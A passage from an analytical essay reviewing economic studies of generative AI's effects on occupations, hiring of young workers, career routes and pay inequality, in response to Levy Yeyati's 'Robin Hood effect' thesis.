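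Older indices may be particularly unreliable. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) tests exposure measures against the same American survey. Exposure to the machine learning that preceded generative AI didn't explain who uses generative AI, and the increase in an occupation's exposure since then predicted use better than its level of exposure did. But *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a study of South Korea, found more use in occupations that scored higher on an index built with Felten's method. There, 52 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

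Levy Yeyati's wage study with Judzik and Barbiero ranks occupations by an index that predates ChatGPT. If that index puts some occupations in the wrong group, the study may understate the differences between exposed and unexposed work.

Levy Yeyati's remark that companies still treat AI as an accessory fits the shallow use that Bick and colleagues found. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, notes that use varies widely among occupations with similar exposure, and attributes this to differences between workers and workplaces. More rounds of the American survey would help explain clerical workers' low use of AI. If their use rises to match their exposure scores, delays and restrictions were probably holding it back. If it doesn't, the scores may have overstated what AI can usefully do for them.

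### Who could find another job

According to the Georgetown Americas Institute, Levy Yeyati told a 2025 seminar that the uneven impact of automation is one of the greatest challenges for policymakers. Some of that unevenness has little to do with AI, because a lawyer with savings in a large city can cope with losing a job more easily than an older clerk in a small town.

In *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, published by Brookings, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well workers could adapt if AI displaced them. They started with the 37.1 million American workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, using task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Those ratings give a task full weight if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half weight if that would need additional software. The ratings don't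 distinguish between AI helping workers with a task and replacing them.

Manning and colleagues then scored each occupation on its workers' savings, age and local population density, and on how well their skills transfer to growing occupations. They found that 26.5 million of the exposed workers were in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt, including software developers and lawyers. Another 6.1 million were in the bottom quarter, and 86 percent of these were women. The largest occupations in this bottom group include office clerks, secretaries and receptionists.

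This is consistent with the Robin Hood effect, because lawyers could lose more pay than receptionists and still find it easier to get another job. But a narrower pay gap could hide serious losses among clerical workers.

The scores are averages for whole occupations, and Manning and colleagues warn that the scores draw mainly on evidence from localized job losses. If AI reduced hiring in several related occupations at once, transferable skills would help workers less. Escobari's earlier maps of job moves suggest this is because workers tend to move to similar jobs. Machine operators mostly did so, and many of those jobs were shrinking too.

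*How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026), another Brookings study, comes closest to Escobari's approach. It examines the routes that workers without a four-year degree take to better pay. "Gateway" occupations are those that people can enter from low-wage jobs and leave for higher-wage ones. The main example is customer service representative, a job that cashiers, bank tellers and receptionists can move into before going on to jobs such as sales representative or human resources assistant.

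Of the 15.6 million workers without degrees who hold highly exposed jobs, nearly 11 million are in Gateway occupations. Almost half of the routes from Gateway occupations to higher-paid ones are also highly exposed. Heck and colleagues use a measure from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that combines what AI can do with records of how people use Claude, so the classification problem that Bick and colleagues describe could affect these figures.

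In testimony to the US Senate, Heck argued that AI can disrupt these routes even without displacing workers. Suppose a company gives the simple questions to a chatbot and hires only experienced representatives for the difficult ones. Nobody loses a job, but a cashier can no longer get hired as a representative. If the company instead uses AI to help new representatives find answers, it might hire cashiers more readily than before.

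Levy Yeyati argues that the most valuable know-how comes from practice. If he is right, a cashier who can't get into customer service also loses the chance to acquire that know-how, which makes the first case look worse. Exposure scores can't distinguish the two cases, but hiring records could, by showing whether companies that adopt AI still hire people from cashier and receptionist jobs and where those people work a few years later.

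## Whether generative AI narrows pay gaps

Levy Yeyati's Robin Hood effect is a claim about pay, but much of the early evidence for it is about output. AI could make output or pay more equal among people who do the same task. It could also narrow the pay gap between occupations or let less qualified people into better jobs, and any of these effects can happen without the others.

### From output to pay

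The idea that AI helps weaker workers most goes back to studies of early systems. In a study first released in 2023, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that novice customer-support agents gained the most from an AI assistant. Experiments with writing tasks and with management consultants had similar results. In all of these studies, a person still did the job with AI's help, unlike when a chatbot answers customers directly.

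Suppose a novice answers 4 questions an hour and a veteran 8, and with AI the novice answers 6 and the veteran 9. The veteran used to answer twice as many as the novice and now answers 1.5 times as many. If the company pays per answer, the pay gap shrinks by the same proportion. Most companies pay by the hour, though, and hourly pay depends on how many people can do the job and how many the company wants. An office with ten novices and ten veterans could answer 120 questions an hour without AI and can answer 150 with it. If customers still ask only 120, the office needs only ten veterans and five novices, and it can get there by not replacing novices who leave. Everyone who stays earns the same as before, but it is harder for new people to get hired.

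Another company might instead hire more novices, who are now better value relative to veterans, and stop paying extra for experience. Pay within customer service would then be more equal, but customer service pay as a whole could still fall further behind management pay.

### When AI lowers the skill a task requires

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, make the most detailed case that AI will narrow pay gaps. In their model, AI can speed up a task, take it over, or lower the skill it requires, which they call simplification. Workers have different levels of manual, math, social, technical and verbal skill, and each task requires a certain level of each. More skill helps in any task, but a worker who falls short of the requirement also pays a penalty. For a single skill, the share of productivity that remains after the penalty is

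$$P = e^{-0.044\,d^2},$$

where $d$ is the shortfall in steps on a seven-point scale, or zero if the worker meets the requirement. Althoff and Reichardt estimated the 0.044 from the skills, jobs and wages of Americans in a survey that has followed them since 1979.

Because the shortfall is squared, lowering a task's requirement helps the least skilled workers most. In the middle one of Althoff and Reichardt's three scenarios, the most common change was a drop of one step. Here is what happens to three invented workers when AI lowers a task's requirement from 5 to 4.

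| Worker's skill | Productivity kept before | Productivity kept after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 84% | 25% |
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 4% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | none |

In the model, people earn what they produce, so pay within the occupation becomes more equal. The job also becomes worth taking for people who would previously have done it badly. As they move in, the occupation produces more, the price of its output falls, and pay there falls relative to other occupations, which narrows the gap between occupations. For example, architects, engineers and scientists have the largest rise in employment share in the model, and their average wages do the worst.

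In the middle scenario, the ratio of pay near the top (the 90th percentile) to pay near the bottom (the 10th) falls by 24 percent, while average wages rise by 28 percent. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly. The result therefore depends on how much AI simplifies tasks, which Althoff and Reichardt estimated by asking language models how much skill each task needs with and without AI. Job ads provide some outside support for their estimates. In occupations where they predicted more simplification, ads asked for less and less expertise after 2022, with no such trend before. But the ads don't show who got the jobs or what the jobs paid.

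The result also weakens when the model includes the cost of adopting AI, which is higher for less educated workers. The pay ratio then falls by 15 percent, and the average wage gain drops from 28 percent to 0.3 percent. The model has no unemployment, so it leaves out novices who can't get hired.

When AI simplifies tasks in the model, the results only partly support Levy Yeyati's argument about know-how. Verbal skill loses the most value, as he would expect if AI supplies what schools teach. But social skill loses value too, which fits poorly with his example of a negotiator who has learned to read a room. Average skill also falls, because people in the model learn by doing tasks somewhat above their level, and easier tasks teach them less.

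Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, also find narrower pay gaps, but in a different way, using a model fitted to British households. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th income percentile were in highly exposed occupations, compared with 15 percent at the 10th. In the model, high earners' wages therefore fall when AI takes over tasks, while low earners gain from higher productivity. The Gini coefficient for wages falls by 1.73 points, but the wealth Gini rises by 7.18 because high earners also own most of the assets that benefit. This result is very close to Levy Yeyati's "mixed blessing". But if AI complements high earners' work, pay gaps narrow less and might not narrow at all. Rockall and colleagues also assumed that AI would spread about as far as earlier automation did, so these figures are not forecasts.

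### Young workers and hiring

The best-known evidence that AI hurts junior workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), who used monthly records through September 2025 from ADP, a large American payroll company. After adjusting for anything that affected a whole firm, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Employment of experienced workers held steady, and pay trends hardly differed by age or exposure.

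An August 2026 update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026) replaces the 16 percent figure with a simpler comparison. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same measure gave 15 percent with data to July 2025, so the gap has widened. The 16 and 19 percent figures are not directly comparable because they come from different measures.

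The gap comes from companies hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than others. The declines were concentrated in occupations where Claude users mostly have the AI do the task for them, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to help with the work.

AI may not have caused all of this. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations falls from 18 percent to 9 percent. If AI hurts young graduates because it supplies what they learned in school, the adjustment removes part of the real effect. If they are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 percent is closer to the truth. Exposed occupations had also boomed in 2020 and were losing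 ground before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, although by then they had only returned to their pre-pandemic position.

The ADP payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 percent in that sample but only 2 percent in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the discrepancy is mostly in education, health care and public administration, and that part of it reflects changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

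Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, used job ads and employment records from 41 countries to study companies that adopt AI. The junior share of the workforce fell at these companies' foreign affiliates, mainly because they added senior staff rather than cut junior jobs. This is less worrying for people already in junior jobs than cuts would be, but it doesn't suggest that workplaces are becoming more equal.

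Many of the 22-year-olds who can't get into occupations exposed to AI have degrees, so evidence about young workers isn't necessarily evidence about less qualified ones. Occupations with few graduates are a more relevant comparison for a cashier hoping to move into customer service. In those occupations too, payroll records show employment falling in the most exposed jobs and growing in the least exposed, and the split extends to workers up to age 30. Experience may therefore protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates. But the records don't show who would otherwise have been hired into the shrinking jobs, so they can't settle whether AI has opened or closed the routes that Escobari studied.

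### What happened to pay in exposed occupations

If AI lowers the value of exposed work, pay for that work should fall, perhaps first for new hires. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, find this pattern in American industries that rely on office and professional work. They used job ads and online career profiles to compare occupations within the same firm, before and after ChatGPT. By 2026, moving from low exposure (the 10th percentile) to high exposure (the 90th) was associated with 8.71 percent lower pay in job ads. Estimated starting pay was 10.76 percent lower, though part of that figure comes from the data provider's model.

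Starting pay fell by about 7.5 percent in junior positions and 3.2 percent in mid-level ones, with no clear change in senior positions. It fell for junior workers of every age, and the largest estimated fall was for those over 40. The rate at which workers in exposed occupations moved directly to another employer also fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 29 percent of the earlier rate, but these workers were no more likely to end up out of work. Azar and colleagues think employers can pay them less because they have fewer good offers elsewhere.

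The effect on inequality is mixed. Junior staff in exposed occupations fell further behind senior staff, the opposite of what one would expect from the customer-support study. But exposed occupations tend to pay well, so lower pay there narrows the gap with other occupations.

In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) compared each exposed occupation with a mix of less exposed ones whose earnings had followed a similar path before ChatGPT. Afterwards, weekly earnings rose by an average of $89 more in the exposed occupations than in the comparison group, in 2010 prices, and unemployment barely changed. Exposed occupations already paid more, so this evidence suggests that the pay gap between occupations widened rather than narrowed.

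| Study | Pay measured | Data run to | How it measures exposure | Pay in more exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, job ads | Offers to new hires | June 2026 | Ratings of what AI could do | 8.7% lower |
| Azar and colleagues, official data | Median hourly pay, all staff | 2025 | Ratings of what AI could do | 4.9% lower |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Base pay, full-time staff | June 2026 | Ratings of what AI could do | Little difference |
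| Chen and colleagues | Average weekly earnings, all staff | August 2025 | Tasks that people bring to Claude | $89 a week higher |

The results differ partly because companies can easily offer new hires less but rarely cut the pay of existing employees. This probably explains why pay falls more in job ads than in official data. It doesn't explain everything, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at young new hires and found no clear link between exposure and starting pay. Job ads list what an employer offers, while payroll records show what the person hired was paid. The payroll study also covers many more industries and leaves out bonuses.

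The period studied also doesn't explain why Chen and colleagues find a rise in pay. Median pay in the official data was already 6.7 percent lower in exposed occupations in 2024, well within the period they cover. The choice of exposure measure doesn't seem to fully explain the difference either, since Azar and colleagues still found lower starting pay when they switched to a measure based on Claude use.

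A more likely explanation is the Census Bureau's new way of recording very high earnings, which also complicates Levy Yeyati's schooling result. The change raised the recorded pay of top earners, who are mostly in exposed occupations, so it would raise an average but not a median. Chen and colleagues mention the change but don't test how much of the $89 it accounts for, so their result is weak evidence that pay rose. The size of the fall is also uncertain. When Azar and colleagues dropped the weights they use to make occupations more comparable, their estimate from official data shrank to about a quarter of what it had been.

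### A test of the experiential-knowledge argument

Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that early experience now adds more to pay in exposed occupations, which also counts against simply extrapolating from the customer-support study. They point out that if AI just helped the least knowledgeable workers most, an extra year of experience should be worth less at every stage of a career. The early-career gain was particularly large for workers with a college credential, whose pay rose by 0.43 percentage points more than before for an extra year of experience three years into their careers, compared with 0.26 for all workers.

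However, this finding depends on which occupations count as exposed. With the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues instead of the Felten index, the return to schooling falls by 0.42 points, not far from the original 0.55, but the early-career gain is much weaker. The late-career result is also uncertain, because there are signs that the decline began before ChatGPT.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues also compared two groups of occupations with little exposure to AI and found a similar fall in the return to schooling, which had started before ChatGPT. Their main comparison shows no such earlier trend, but this second one shows that the value of schooling can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. They found no change in the value of experience between the two low-exposure groups, which makes the experience result harder to dismiss.

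Levy Yeyati is testing his own theory, so the rough independent check in the payroll study is useful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations by how much they rely on documented knowledge and how much on knowledge from practice. Employment of young workers grew more slowly where documented knowledge mattered more, but this link is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for education. Employment of experienced workers grew faster where practice mattered more, and this link remains significant after the same adjustment. This supports the claim that know-how is becoming more valuable, although employment is only indirect evidence about pay.

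### How the authors could reply

Levy Yeyati could fairly reply that most of this evidence compares junior workers with senior ones, while the Robin Hood effect concerns differences between more and less qualified workers. On his theory, a new law graduate is the kind of worker who should lose, having years of schooling but little practice. Lower starting pay for such graduates would fit the theory, as would lower pay in well-paid occupations generally.

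The reply is less convincing for junior staff over 40, or for exposed jobs that don't require a degree. It also leaves the second half of the claim with little support. Levy Yeyati estimates that workers in exposed occupations with only 12 years of schooling lost pay too, though less. The wage data therefore offer some evidence that AI lowers pay for the most qualified, but the evidence that it helps the less qualified still comes mainly from experiments and models.

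Escobari's advice to look at complementarity fits these studies fairly well, since young people's employment fell mainly where AI does the task for the user. There is also some support for learning to use AI. Azar and colleagues found that new hires who listed AI skills on their profiles had starting pay 8 to 9 percent higher than comparable colleagues who didn't, though they may well have been paid more for other reasons. Starting pay fell where more of the staff listed such skills, so the advantage may not last once everyone has them.
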